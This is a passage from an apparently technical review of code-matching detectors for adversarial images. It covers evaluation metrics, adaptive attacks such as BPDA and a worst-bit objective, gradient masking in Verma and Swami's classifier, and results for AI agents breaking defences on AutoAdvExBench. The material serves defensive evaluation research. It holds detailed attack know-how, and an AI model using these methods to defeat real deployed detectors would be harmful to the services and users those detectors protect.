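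A detector can also use the raw outputs before rounding them to bits. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, find the class probabilities that, used as weights, bring the average of the codewords closest to those outputs. They use the remaining error as an alarm. A larger error means the bits are less consistent with one another.

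They also ran a control that the key-based network's paper lacks. On street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, they scored each detector by how often it ranked an altered image as more suspicious than an unaltered one, where guessing gives 50%. Some images were altered by attacks and others by plain noise. An ordinary network with an alarm based on how uncertain its answer was scored 72.5%. A network with one-hot labels and the leftover-error alarm scored 76.9%, and with a Hadamard code it scored 80.4%. So checking for contradictions added 4.4 points, and the code added another 3.5. The gain is real but modest, and the attacks were standard ones that were not designed to keep the bits consistent.

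### Steering towards one codeword

An attacker who knows the code has no reason to produce random strings. The task is to pick a wrong class and move the outputs to that class's row. Take Dietterich and Bakiri's 15-bit code and an attacker who wants a picture of a 4 to pass as a 9:

| Bits | Their values for a 4 | Their values for a 9 | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 14 | 1011100 | 0100011 | flip |
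| 2, 3, 6, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 15 | 11001001 | 11001001 | hold |

For the altered 4 to match the target digit's code, seven of the 15 output bits must flip and the other eight must stay the same. Bit 1, for example, is 1 for even digits, so it must change to 0, the value for odd digits. Bit 15 is 1 for every digit except 1, so it must stay 1.

Under the exact-match rule, an attack must flip the right bits and leave the rest unchanged. If it flipped all seven bits but had an independent 10% chance of disturbing each of the other eight, the whole string would match only 43% of the time. A tolerance of two makes the attack easier, since five of the seven flips are then enough if the other eight bits stay unchanged.

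A random 15-bit string would match the code for 9 once in 32,768 tries, but that probability is a poor guide to how hard the attack is. A change that makes the hidden layers respond as they do to a genuine 9 will flip the seven bits that must change and keep the other eight. The dependence between bits that kept the long codes accurate on unaltered images therefore helps the attacker. An attacker who can compute gradients can also include all 15 bits in the loss, with a penalty for each one on the wrong side of its threshold. Zhang and colleagues built their attack on this principle, pushing the outputs towards the values in one chosen codeword.

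## How is the accuracy of such a detector measured?

An attack on a code-matching detector can end with the detector giving the right label, rejecting the input, or accepting it with a wrong label. Only the last is a success for the attacker. An ordinary classifier is either right or wrong about each input, so one percentage describes its accuracy. Because a detector has three possible outcomes, two papers can report a "detection rate" and mean different things.

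### One set of results, several percentages

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 unaltered images through a detector. It labels 980 correctly, rejects 10 and accepts 10 with a wrong label. The tester then attacks 1,000 images, and the detector labels 600 correctly, rejects 380 and accepts 20 with a wrong label.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Unaltered images with the right label, out of all unaltered images | 98% |
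| False rejection rate | Unaltered images that the detector rejects, out of all unaltered images | 1% |
| Error rate | Attacked images that the detector accepts with a wrong label, out of all attacked images | 2% |
| Detection rate, as in Zhao and colleagues | Attacked images that the detector rejects or labels correctly, out of all attacked images | 98% |
| Detection rate, as in Zhu and colleagues | Attacked images that the detector rejects, out of those it rejects or mislabels | 95% |
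| Robust accuracy, right answers only | Attacked images with the right label, out of all attacked images | 60% |
| Robust accuracy with rejection | Attacked images with the right label or a rejection, out of all attacked images | 98% |

Because Zhao and colleagues count a correct classification as a detection, their detection rate is always 100% minus the error rate. An attack that changed nothing would therefore produce a detection rate close to 100%.

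Zhu and colleagues leave correctly labelled attacked images out of their detection rate, which creates the opposite problem. If the detector had labelled 900 attacked images correctly, rejected 80 and mislabelled 20, the rate would fall from 95% to 80%, even though the same number of attacks got through. If every attacked image keeps its correct label, the rate is zero divided by zero. This happened in one of their tests, a PGD attack on MNIST, so they could not report a rate.

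Robust accuracy comes from work on classifiers that never reject an input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* popularised the term, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which defines it as accuracy on the test set under a PGD attack with a fixed number of steps. With a detector, the tester has to decide whether a rejection counts as a success. Counting rejections as failures gives 60% in the example, and this suits a system that must act on every input. Counting them as successes raises the result to 98%, which is appropriate if the system has what Zhao and colleagues call "fallback solutions", such as a person who looks at doubtful cases.

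In their white-box tests, Zhu and colleagues attacked each image once for every wrong class, or nine times when there are ten classes. If the error rate counts each attempt separately, as their formula suggests, a 2% error rate could mean that up to 18% of the images have at least one successful attack, which is enough for an attacker who doesn't care which wrong label comes out.

They also tested the codes on images that nobody had attacked, to avoid assuming any particular attack. They added random noise to 100 copies of each of 1,000 test images and counted each rejection as a detection. If a user's camera produced similarly noisy images, the same rejections would be false alarms.

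Some attacks have no limit on the size of the change and look for the smallest one that works. They always succeed if the change can be large enough, so testers report its size. For HopSkipJump, Zhu and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image and reported the median L2 distance.

### The price in false rejections

A detector that rejects everything has an error rate of zero and a detection rate of 100% under both definitions. Figures for attacked images therefore mean little without the false rejection rate, and comparisons between detectors are fair only if they reject the same share of unaltered images. The cleanest method is to report attack success at a fixed false rejection rate. The tester adjusts the detector until it rejects, say, 1% of unaltered images, then runs the attack at that setting and reports the share of attacked images that pass with a wrong label.

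A code-matching detector can't always be set to a chosen false positive rate, because its tolerance changes in whole bits. In the earlier 20-bit example, requiring an exact match rejects 18.2% of good images, a tolerance of one bit rejects 1.7%, and a tolerance of two rejects 0.1%, so no setting gives 1%.

The raw outputs allow finer control of the false rejection rate. Zhu and colleagues scale each output to lie between 0 and 1, then round it to 1 if it is above 0.9 and to 0 if it is below 0.1. Values in between become 0.5, which matches neither bit. Moving the two cut-offs would change the false rejection rate gradually.

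Zhu and colleagues compared their detector with others by adjusting the others until their clean accuracy was as close as possible to that of the new detector. Detectors with the same clean accuracy can still reject different numbers of unaltered images. A detector with 95% clean accuracy might reject 5% of unaltered images and mislabel none, or reject 1% and mislabel 4%. In most of the comparisons, two of the other detectors rejected fewer unaltered images than Zhu and colleagues' detector did, so part of its advantage on attacked images may come from being stricter.

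Görnhardt and colleagues reported a ranking score of 80.4% for their Hadamard-coded detector. This measure doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it averages over every possible one, including many that no one would use. If the suspicion scores of attacked and unaltered images followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with a ranking score of 80.4% would catch only about 13% of attacks when its threshold was set to wrongly reject 1% of unaltered images.

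Even a 1% false rejection rate can be too high if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images, one in 10,000 of which is an attack, and its detector rejects 95% of attacks and 1% of unaltered images. It catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also rejects 9,999 of the 999,900 unaltered images. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real, so a person checking them would go through about 106 for each attack found. For half of the alarms to be real while the detector still catches 95% of attacks, it could reject no more than about one unaltered image in 10,500.

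The rate of attacks isn't constant, though. An attacker who uses HopSkipJump may send thousands of altered versions of one picture, so a much larger share of the alarms would be real during the attack. The service would do better to look for bursts of rejections from one user than to treat each alarm separately. Looking for bursts doesn't help against an attacker who prepares the image elsewhere and sends it once.

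### What makes an evaluation adaptive?

All figures for attacked images depend on the attack used. If an attack fails, either there was no adversarial example within the budget or the attack missed it. A test therefore gives only an upper bound on a detector's robustness, which a better attack could lower. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, requires adaptive attacks for this reason, along with a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defence works.

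The checklist also recommends comparing attacks image by image. Suppose three attacks each get 20 of 1,000 images past a detector. Each attack has a 2% success rate, but if they succeed on different images, an attacker who tries all three has a 6% success rate.

The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* sorts attackers by what they know about the detector. An attacker with no knowledge of it attacks only the classifier. One with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and which features it uses, and has to estimate the rest. One with perfect knowledge has the detector's architecture, training data and output. A detector's results can differ greatly between these cases, so a paper has to specify which kind of attacker was used.

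Oblivious attacks are useful mainly as a sanity check. A detector that misses their images needs no further testing, but one that catches them may still fail against an adaptive attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found a gap between the two kinds of attack when it tested simple ways of cleaning pictures of web-shop pages before a model reads them. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the cleaning and 8.3% against one who took it into account. With random noise instead, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the ranges for the two kinds of attacker don't overlap.

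That attack used two standard tools that also matter for class codes. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles a step that has no useful gradient, such as compression or rounding. The attacker runs the real step to compute the output and uses a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles a randomised defence by averaging the gradient over several random draws.

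Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defences they studied without any new techniques, so having the tools isn't enough for a sound evaluation. Many of the original papers had reused an adaptive attack that worked on some earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks in every case, usually close to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. They describe six recurring themes, which apply to code-matching detectors as follows.

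- Attack the full defence, or something close to it. The loss has to involve all the bits that the detector checks. Since rounding the outputs to bits destroys the gradient, the attacker works with the raw outputs, which is a simple case of BPDA.
- Find the parts that matter. A defence may have many components, and breaking one or two of them may be enough to make it fail.
- Change the objective if a different one is easier. Aiming for a particular wrong class can be easier to set up than aiming for any mistake. Another option, which worked against many detectors, is to copy the inner-layer values of a genuine image from another class. An attack on the key-based network through its hidden layers would be of this kind.
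- Use a consistent loss, meaning one whose higher values always correspond to a stronger attack.
- Try several ways of optimising the same loss, including more steps and more starting points. Sometimes an attack that only queries the model does better than one that uses its gradients.
- If the defence includes training on attacked images, generate them with a strong adaptive attack. Many defences that added such training to some other idea ended up less robust than the training alone.

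Consistency is the easiest of these to get wrong with a class code. In the four-class example, the ship's code is 01000. An attacker might try to push every output as far as possible from the ship's value. If this worked completely, the output would be 10111, which belongs to no class. The detector would reject the image, so the attack would fail even though its loss was at its highest. Zhu and colleagues noticed this problem with untargeted attacks, so they aimed at each wrong class in turn.

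The most common theme, attacking the full defence, came up in only seven of the thirteen cases, including Verma and Swami's error-correcting-code classifier. A paper can follow all six themes and still use a weak attack, so testers need a way to tell when an attack has failed because of its own flaws.

### Signs that the attack has failed

The clearest sign that an attack is flawed is that it succeeds on fewer than 100% of images even with no limit on how much it can change them. Without a limit, the attacker can replace a picture of a ship with a real photograph of a truck that the detector already accepts, so a successful attack exists for every image.

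An attack's success rate should also rise with the budget, because an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.3 can still change it by only 0.2. In Zhao and colleagues' FGSM results, however, the key-based network caught more images at 0.3 than at 0.2. FGSM always takes a step of the full size, so it can't use the smaller change even when that would work better. The higher figure at 0.3 is due to this limitation and shouldn't count as extra robustness.

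Other signs come from comparing attacks. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020), which concerns the binary digits of pixel values and not class codes, goes through checks that Athalye and colleagues proposed. Attacks with many steps should beat FGSM, and white-box attacks should beat black-box ones, since an attacker with more information can always ignore it. If the order is reversed, that usually suggests gradient masking.

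Published evaluations still fail these checks. Sabre, a 2024 defence that filters noise out of images, seemed to do better against 100 steps of PGD than against a single step of FGSM. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points this out and notes that Sabre's paper tested no adaptive or gradient-free attacks. Sabre's paper also reported 30% accuracy under attack for a competing network trained on PGD examples, when the correct figure was over 90%. Changing one line of Sabre's code was enough to break the defence.

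Standard attack software helps with some of these problems. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs several complementary attacks with no settings to tune, and it lowered the reported robustness of many models. But a fixed set of attacks isn't designed for any particular detector, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against relying on ready-made attack code without checking that it works.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test an attack by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it. Starting from one test image, the tester draws random points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge. The tester keeps the network's hidden layers and trains a new two-class final layer to separate the inner points from the edge points. If the layer separates them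 perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example for the new classifier. The tester then runs the original attack on this classifier and repeats the process for many images. A random search with a similar number of tries shows whether the planted examples were too easy to find.

Eleven of thirteen published evaluations of defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. Failing the test means that the evaluation gives no reason to trust the defence, but it doesn't prove that the defence is broken.

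An attack on a detector has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples are ones the detector accepts. A detector tuned for the original task may reject very little in the test's artificial task, so an attack that ignores the detector might pass. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find an example the detector rejects, which it can't do reliably without taking the detector into account.

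A code-matching detector needs a special version of the test, because the test replaces the final layer and leaves the detector unchanged, but in the key-based network the final layer produces the bits that the detector checks. Zimmermann and colleagues expected that unusual defences would need their own variants, and making one seems worthwhile here.

### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each of their thirteen attacks had to be tuned to its defence. At the time, automation meant a fixed program like AutoAttack. AI agents that read a defence's code and write their own attacks do this tuning themselves.

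Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well agents can break defences. They searched nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years for defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, but they got 51 implementations from 46 papers working. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course, which are closer to homework exercises. An agent receives a defence's code, the budget and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it alters the images so that the defence's accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy.

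The latest figures are in the July 2025 conference version, where Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest group of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. The best single model they report, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% and 79%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke almost as many of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences, so success on the exercises is a poor guide to success against real defences.

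The preprint, from March of that year, shows where agents got stuck. The best model on real defences at that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could run 31 of the 51 in the required form. It obtained usable gradients for 22, got a one-step attack working on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. Most failures happened before the attack began. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. A defence can therefore survive this benchmark only because its code is old.

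Some results may also be too generous to the model, because other researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences and it might have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, since giving the model the attack paper barely helped.

The claim, made six years ago, that adaptive attacks can't be automated no longer holds in general. Agents had broken 37% of the real defences by mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so that figure is probably too low for today's agents. Agents have also designed attacks on related problems. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) used them to design attacks that reveal whether a given record was in a model's training data, and in *Claudini*, they found attacks on language models that beat existing methods. Still, no fixed method works against every defence.

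Running such an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the preprint, depending on the model, so anyone proposing a detector could afford to run one first. A detector that only matches codes, like the key-based network, should also be easier for agents to attack than most, because only the rounding and the table lookup lack a gradient, and the raw outputs are an obvious substitute for both. This doesn't apply to the pseudorandom classifiers from Zhu and colleagues, which also scramble every pixel value with a keyed hash function. When they replaced that step with a smooth substitute, its gradients were too extreme to use.

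## What happens when the attacker optimises against the code?

The key-based network has not been tested against an attacker who targets its code, but a similar classifier by Verma and Swami has. This classifier uses a public code table and picks the class whose codeword fits best, so it tries to correct altered images instead of rejecting them. Verma and Swami also claimed that it tends to give such images low confidence, which would let a user reject them. Two groups then optimised attacks directly against the classifier's bits. Both found it easy to fool, and one also produced altered images that it labelled with more confidence than normal ones.

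### Turning bits into probabilities

Verma and Swami begin with a flaw in softmax. With two classes, it gives both a probability above 10% only when their logits are within about 2.2 of each other. Otherwise one class gets at least 90%, so an attacker can cause a confident mistake by moving a single logit far enough.

Their classifier gives each class a row of a Hadamard matrix and keeps the entries as +1 and −1. The network produces one raw output z per bit, and the tanh function squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The probability of class k is then

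p(k) = max( σ(z) · Cₖ , 0 ) / Σᵢ max( σ(z) · Cᵢ , 0 )

where σ(z) is the list of squeezed outputs and Cₖ is the codeword of class k. The dot means that each output is multiplied by the matching entry of the codeword and the products are added up. This sum, the correlation, equals the code length when every bit agrees perfectly, and zero when half the bits agree and half disagree. The max replaces negative correlations with zero, since a probability can't be negative.

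Suppose a four-bit code assigns ++++ to cat, +−+− to dog, ++−− to ship and +−−+ to truck. If all four outputs for a cat photograph are +1, their correlations with the codes are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and cat gets a probability of 1. If an attacker pushes the second output to −1, the correlations become 2, 2, −2 and 2, so cat, dog and truck get one third each, whereas softmax would have given a confident wrong answer. To give dog a probability of 1, the attacker has to flip the fourth output as well.

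To keep the bits from failing together, Verma and Swami also split them among four separate networks. On CIFAR-10 they reported these accuracies, with a PGD budget of 0.031 (8/255) per pixel:

| Classifier | Unaltered images | PGD | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 86.4% | 7.0% | 8% |
| One network, 16-bit code | 86.6% | 9.9% | 8% |
| Four networks, 16-bit code | 88.8% | 51.5% | 76% |
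| Four networks, 32-bit code | 89.1% | 57.4% | 78% |
| Four networks, 64-bit code | 89.6% | 60.1% | 76% |
| Network trained on PGD examples | 87.1% | 47.0% | 8% |

The coded classifiers beat the adversarially trained network without seeing any attacked images in training. They had at most 3.3 million parameters, compared with 45.9 million for that network. Reviewers at NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that accepted the work, called the results "very promising", especially those on CIFAR-10.

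Verma and Swami also looked at the probability that each classifier gave to its chosen class. On normal MNIST images, this probability was nearly always high for the coded classifiers. On attacked images, it was often low for them, but often stayed high for the softmax network and the adversarially trained network. When a coded classifier gave a high probability to a wrong label, the altered image often looked like that wrong class to a person. If this held up against stronger attacks, a user could reject every image with a low top probability, and most of the remaining mistakes would be ones a person might make too.

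### Two results that looked too good

On MNIST, the 16-bit classifier with four networks correctly labelled every image from the Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack normally has no limit on how much it can change an image, so unless Verma and Swami set one, the attack was not working properly.

The second warning came from a graph of accuracy against the PGD budget. Verma and Swami pointed out that accuracy on MNIST falls towards zero as the budget grows, and took this as "crucial evidence" that the robustness was real and not a product of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same graph, because accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. As Verma and Swami noted, an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can get more than about 11% right, the share of the most common digit. The attack was therefore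 missing adversarial examples that can be made without any optimisation.

### Which steps hid the gradient?

Tramèr and colleagues found the likely cause in the source code. To compute the loss that PGD uses, the program squeezes the networks' raw outputs, combines them into class probabilities, takes the logarithm, applies softmax and takes another logarithm for the cross-entropy. They describe this chain as "exceptionally numerically unstable".

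The squeezing step uses the tanh function, which is steep near zero and almost flat further out. Its slope is 1 at z = 0, about 0.01 at z = 3 and less than one hundred-millionth at z = 10. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, tanh of anything above about 9 rounds to exactly 1, and the computed slope is exactly zero. So the attacker gets little information from the gradient about how to change the bits that the network is surest about, including some that the attacker needs to flip.

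The later steps cancel mathematically. Softmax undoes the first logarithm if the probabilities add up to one, so the second logarithm gives the same result as the first. But a computer loses precision at each step, especially when a probability is close to 0 or 1, and the Hadamard code makes such values common. When the outputs match a codeword perfectly, every other class has a correlation of exactly zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The max in the formula also gives any class with a slightly negative correlation a probability of zero and no gradient that would raise it.

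The arithmetic applied to the networks' outputs hid the gradients. Verma and Swami had argued that hidden gradients were unlikely to explain their results because the networks consist of standard components, but that argument held only for the networks themselves.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm, and replaced the cross-entropy loss with the hinge loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which compares the true class's score with the highest score among the other classes. This alone reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to below 20% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, repeated each attempt from five random starting points, and kept an image if any of the 100 PGD steps fooled the classifier, even if the last step didn't. Accuracy fell below 5%, compared with the 57% that Verma and Swami had reported at the same budget.

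The refinements matter more than they may seem to. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, rebuilt classifiers of this kind and tried the changes to the attack separately. One of their versions had a 64-bit code, with most layers shared within each group of four bits, and a decoder that already left out the extra logarithm. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.031, it had these accuracies:

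| Change to the PGD attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy loss) | 34.1% |
| Hinge loss | 12.0% |
| Hinge loss, squeezing removed | 11.8% |
| Hinge loss, last successful image kept | 5.6% |

In this version, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the choice of loss and the rule for keeping images. Removing the squeezing made almost no difference overall, but removing it without changing the loss weakened the attack. When the attack kept its last successful image but used cross-entropy, accuracy was 31.3% with the squeezing and 45.4% without it. This is probably because the 64 unsqueezed outputs add up to very large class scores, which push softmax outputs so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient vanishes. Fixing one numerical problem can expose another, so a failed attack on a coded classifier is weak evidence of robustness even if the attacker has already removed the obvious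 obstacle.

A later check supports this account. Zimmermann and colleagues ran their test with planted adversarial examples on thirteen defences, including this classifier. Because the classifier combines several outputs, they had to adapt the test by training a group of two-class final layers. The original evaluation failed because it found fewer than 95% of the planted examples, while the stronger attack passed.

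### Pushing up the worst-matching bit

Tramèr and colleagues were content with any wrong label. Zhang and colleagues set themselves the harder task of reaching a particular wrong class, chosen at random for each image. They first adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack by replacing the logits in its loss with the correlations. But the correlations come after the squeezing, so they respond weakly to changes in the image. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that an attack could change one output bit while leaving the others almost untouched, because the network learns each bit as a task of its own. They therefore designed an attack that works on one bit at a time:

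minimise ‖δ‖₂ − λ · min( c , minᵢ 2tᵢzᵢ(x + δ) )

Here δ is the change to the image x, and ‖δ‖₂ is its size. The target class's codeword has entries tᵢ, each +1 or −1, and zᵢ is the raw output for bit i. The product 2tᵢzᵢ is positive if the output is on the correct side of zero for the target class and negative if it is on the wrong side. The inner minimum picks the bit that fits the target worst. The attack pushes that bit until another becomes the worst, and continues until all bits reach the margin c. The constant λ sets the weight of a better fit relative to a smaller change, and a search finds its best value, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

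In the four-class example, the ship has raw outputs −2.1, 3.4, −1.8, −4.0 and −2.7. If the attacker wants the truck's codeword, 00100, which becomes −1, −1, +1, −1, −1 in the new notation, the five products are 4.2, −6.8, −3.6, 8.0 and 5.4. The second bit is the worst, so the attack lowers the second output first. Once that output falls below 1.8, the third bit is the worst, and the attack raises the third output. If these changes push the first output above zero, the first bit will eventually become the worst and the attack will lower its output again. The objective therefore covers both the bits that have to flip and those that have to stay the same.

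Zhang and colleagues built their own coded classifiers to attack. They followed Verma and Swami's advice to keep the bits independent, and went further by giving each bit its own branch of the network. The branches share the first six layers and each have ten of their own. The code has 16 bits for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a set of traffic-sign photographs with 32 classes, it has 32 bits, because Verma and Swami had suggested that longer codes might resist attack better. On unaltered images, the classifiers made errors on 2.14% of the MNIST digits, 13.9% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.28% of the signs.

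The next table gives the results for 300 images from each set. Success means the classifier chose the target class. Zhang and colleagues report the size of the change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a higher number means a smaller change. The figures in brackets give the equivalent root-mean-square change per pixel, in brightness levels out of 255.

| Image set | Worst-bit attack | Adapted Carlini-Wagner attack | Carlini-Wagner attack on an ordinary network |
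|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% at 38.4 dB (3.1) | 92.6% at 37.0 dB (3.6) | 100% at 40.0 dB (2.6) |
| Traffic signs | 93.3% at 39.0 dB (2.9) | 42.3% at 39.2 dB (2.8) | 81.5% at 42.5 dB (1.9) |
| MNIST | 72.3% at 22.4 dB (19.5) | 57.6% at 20.4 dB (24.5) | 78.0% at 25.3 dB (13.9) |

The low success rate on MNIST is weak evidence that the classifier is robust. These attacks too have no limit on the size of the change, so the failures come from the optimisation. With 100 steps per round of the search for λ, the worst-bit attack succeeded on 29.3% of the MNIST images. With 2,000 steps and a better starting value, it succeeded on 72.3%, and a longer run would probably have raised the rate further. Attacks also failed in 22% of cases against the ordinary network, which has no defence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that high robustness is simply easy to get on MNIST.

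The size of the change is the better guide to what the code achieves. Fooling the coded classifier took a larger change than fooling the ordinary network, by about 20% on CIFAR-10, 40% on MNIST and 50% on the traffic signs. These ratios are rough because each average covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, so they compare different sets of images. They suggest that the code makes the attacker's task harder, but by less than a factor of two. A change of three levels out of 255 is still far too small for most people to notice.

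The traffic-sign results show that the design of the attack matters more for long codes. On traffic signs, the worst-bit attack had more than double the success rate of the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack, while on CIFAR-10 their success rates were only six points apart. An attack that works on the total correlation can make progress on the easy bits without changing the hard ones, and a 32-bit code has more hard bits. An attacker who had tried only the Carlini-Wagner attack would have concluded that 32 bits gave real protection.

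Zhang and colleagues also tried an existing attack called LOTS, which moves the raw outputs towards those that the network gives for 50 genuine images of the target class, without using the codeword. LOTS did about as well as the worst-bit attack on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on MNIST, but got no higher than 42% on the traffic signs. It took about 80 seconds per image, compared with about 800 for the worst-bit attack.

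### Confidence that the attacker can choose

The figures above are for a margin of c = 0, which asks only that the outputs reach the boundary. Images like these do look doubtful to the classifier, as Verma and Swami had found. In a run on CIFAR-10 with 500 steps, the target class received an average probability of only 0.546. Zhang and colleagues then raised the margin:

| Margin c | Least distance from zero for any bit | Success | Change (levels out of 255) | Probability left for the true class |
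|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.0% | 3.0 | 0.194 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 87.6% | 3.4 | 0.063 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 86.3% | 3.6 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 2 | 85.1% | 4.0 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 82.7% | 4.3 | 0.001 |

At c = 5, the classifier gave the target class an average probability of 0.993 on adversarial images. It gave the true class of unaltered images an average of only 0.908, so a threshold that rejected low-confidence images would reject normal images before adversarial ones. A defender could instead reject images with suspiciously high confidence, but the attacker can choose a value of c at which the confidence looks normal.

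Verma and Swami were right that the correlation formula creates a large region of low confidence between the classes. By their account, an attack that pushes in the wrong direction ends up there. But a gradient attack that aims at the whole codeword passes through this region, which on CIFAR-10 required a change of 4.3 levels instead of 3.0. They measured low confidence because the attacks they used stopped early.

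### Would an exact match stop these attacks?

Both groups attacked a classifier that always gives an answer. Tramèr and colleagues end their analysis by asking the reader, as an exercise, whether the classifier would be more robust if it returned a class only when every bit of the codeword agreed and rejected the input otherwise. They note that this would lower accuracy on normal images. The key-based network uses the same rejection rule.

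The results at c = 0 are inconclusive. The classifier picks the class with the highest correlation, so an image can count as a success while some of its bits are still wrong. In a 16-bit Hadamard code, the true class and the target differ in eight bits, and the target overtakes the true class once slightly more than half of those bits have flipped. The exact-match rule would reject such an image.

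If an image reaches the margin c = 5, then 2tᵢzᵢ is at least 5 for every bit, since the objective takes the minimum over all of them. Each raw output therefore has the same sign as the corresponding bit of the target's codeword. Rounding the outputs by sign gives that codeword exactly, so the exact-match rule accepts the image. On this reasoning, the attack would have got past an exact-match detector on 82.7% of the CIFAR-10 images, though Zhang and colleagues did not test an exact-match rule.

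This depends on whether the images counted had really reached the margin. The paper states that images that did not were left out, and that this is why the success rate falls as c rises. The reported probabilities agree with this. If every output is at least 2.5 from zero on the correct side, the correlation formula gives the target class a probability of at least 0.98, and the measured average was 0.993. If one bit were wrong and the other fifteen perfect, the target's probability would be at most 0.88, assuming the code uses the first ten rows of a Sylvester matrix and ignoring the one bit that is the same for every class. With an average of 0.993, there can be only a few such images.

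The adapted Carlini-Wagner attack gives a second, weaker confirmation. Its margin is the target's lead in correlation over every other class. The largest possible lead is 16, because any two codewords differ on eight bits and each of those bits adds at most two. At a margin of 15, every bit that separates the target from another class must be correct, since one wrong bit would cap the lead at 14. The attack still succeeded on 42.3% of the images at that setting.

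Exact matching seems to make an attack harder without preventing it. A margin just above zero is enough to match every bit. At c = 1.5, the attack succeeded on one fewer image out of 300 than at c = 0, and the changes to the images were about 13% larger. A stricter detector could reject outputs too close to the boundary, as Zhu and colleagues do by discarding values between 0.1 and 0.9. On that scale, an output of 2.5 becomes 0.993 after tanh, so images at c = 5 would pass this test too.

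The stricter rule also rejects more normal images. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of their normal CIFAR-10 images match a codeword in every bit. But the classifier mislabels 13.9% of these images even with the lenient rule, and it is less confident about them than about the attacked images at c = 5. So a rule that requires a closer match to a codeword would probably reject more of the normal images than of the attacked ones.

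One gap in this argument is the budget. The root-mean-square change is 4.3 levels, but the attack doesn't restrict single pixels, so some may have moved by more than the usual L-infinity limit of 8. The success rate of the worst-bit attack within that limit is unknown.

The second gap is the shared layers. Philippon and Gagné counted how many bits their attacks flipped within a budget of 0.031. When the bits shared layers, the most common number was the full distance between the closest codewords, such as eight bits out of 16. That would happen if the attacks had turned one codeword into another, but a string can also be eight bits from the true codeword without matching any other. When each bit had its own network, the attacks often flipped only about as many bits as they needed to mislead a nearest-codeword decoder. An exact-match rule would reject those images, so exact matching may help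 more when the bits are fully separate. But the attacks did not need to flip the remaining bits, and Philippon and Gagné did not try an attack that aims for a full match.

It is also unclear whether newer detectors that measure how far the outputs are from any consistent answer would withstand an attacker who optimises against them. Görnhardt and colleagues credit Verma and Swami with demonstrating better adversarial robustness, but their review of earlier work mentions neither of the attacks on Verma and Swami's classifier. Görnhardt and colleagues' simplest alarm is the leftover error, which an attack could bring close to zero by driving every output to the target's codeword. They mention as an advantage for training that every step of their decoding has a gradient, but an attacker can use the gradients too. Another version of their alarm compares the leftover error with the amount that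 is normal for the network's level of confidence, so an attacker would have to imitate a normal error instead of removing it. None of the attacks in their main experiments is designed to remove or imitate the error.

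## Does keeping the code secret protect the detector?

Zhang and colleagues could attack every output bit because they knew which value each bit should take. An attacker who doesn't know the code can't write a loss that targets each bit this way, but can still look for an altered image that most networks would misclassify. Such an image may pass the detector even if the attacker never guesses the code. Published tests suggest that secrecy makes attacks harder, but by much less than one would expect from the number of possible codes.

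### Counting the possible codes

Zhao and colleagues point out that the number of useful columns, which is 511 for ten digits, grows exponentially with the number of classes. They conclude that an attacker cannot feasibly find the right code.

A computer could try all 511 columns in an instant, so the argument rests on the number of possible complete tables. Seven columns allow at most 511⁷ tables (about 9 × 10¹⁸), and twenty allow about 10⁵⁴. Zhao and colleagues add that a column could sort the classes into more than two groups, which would make the number larger.

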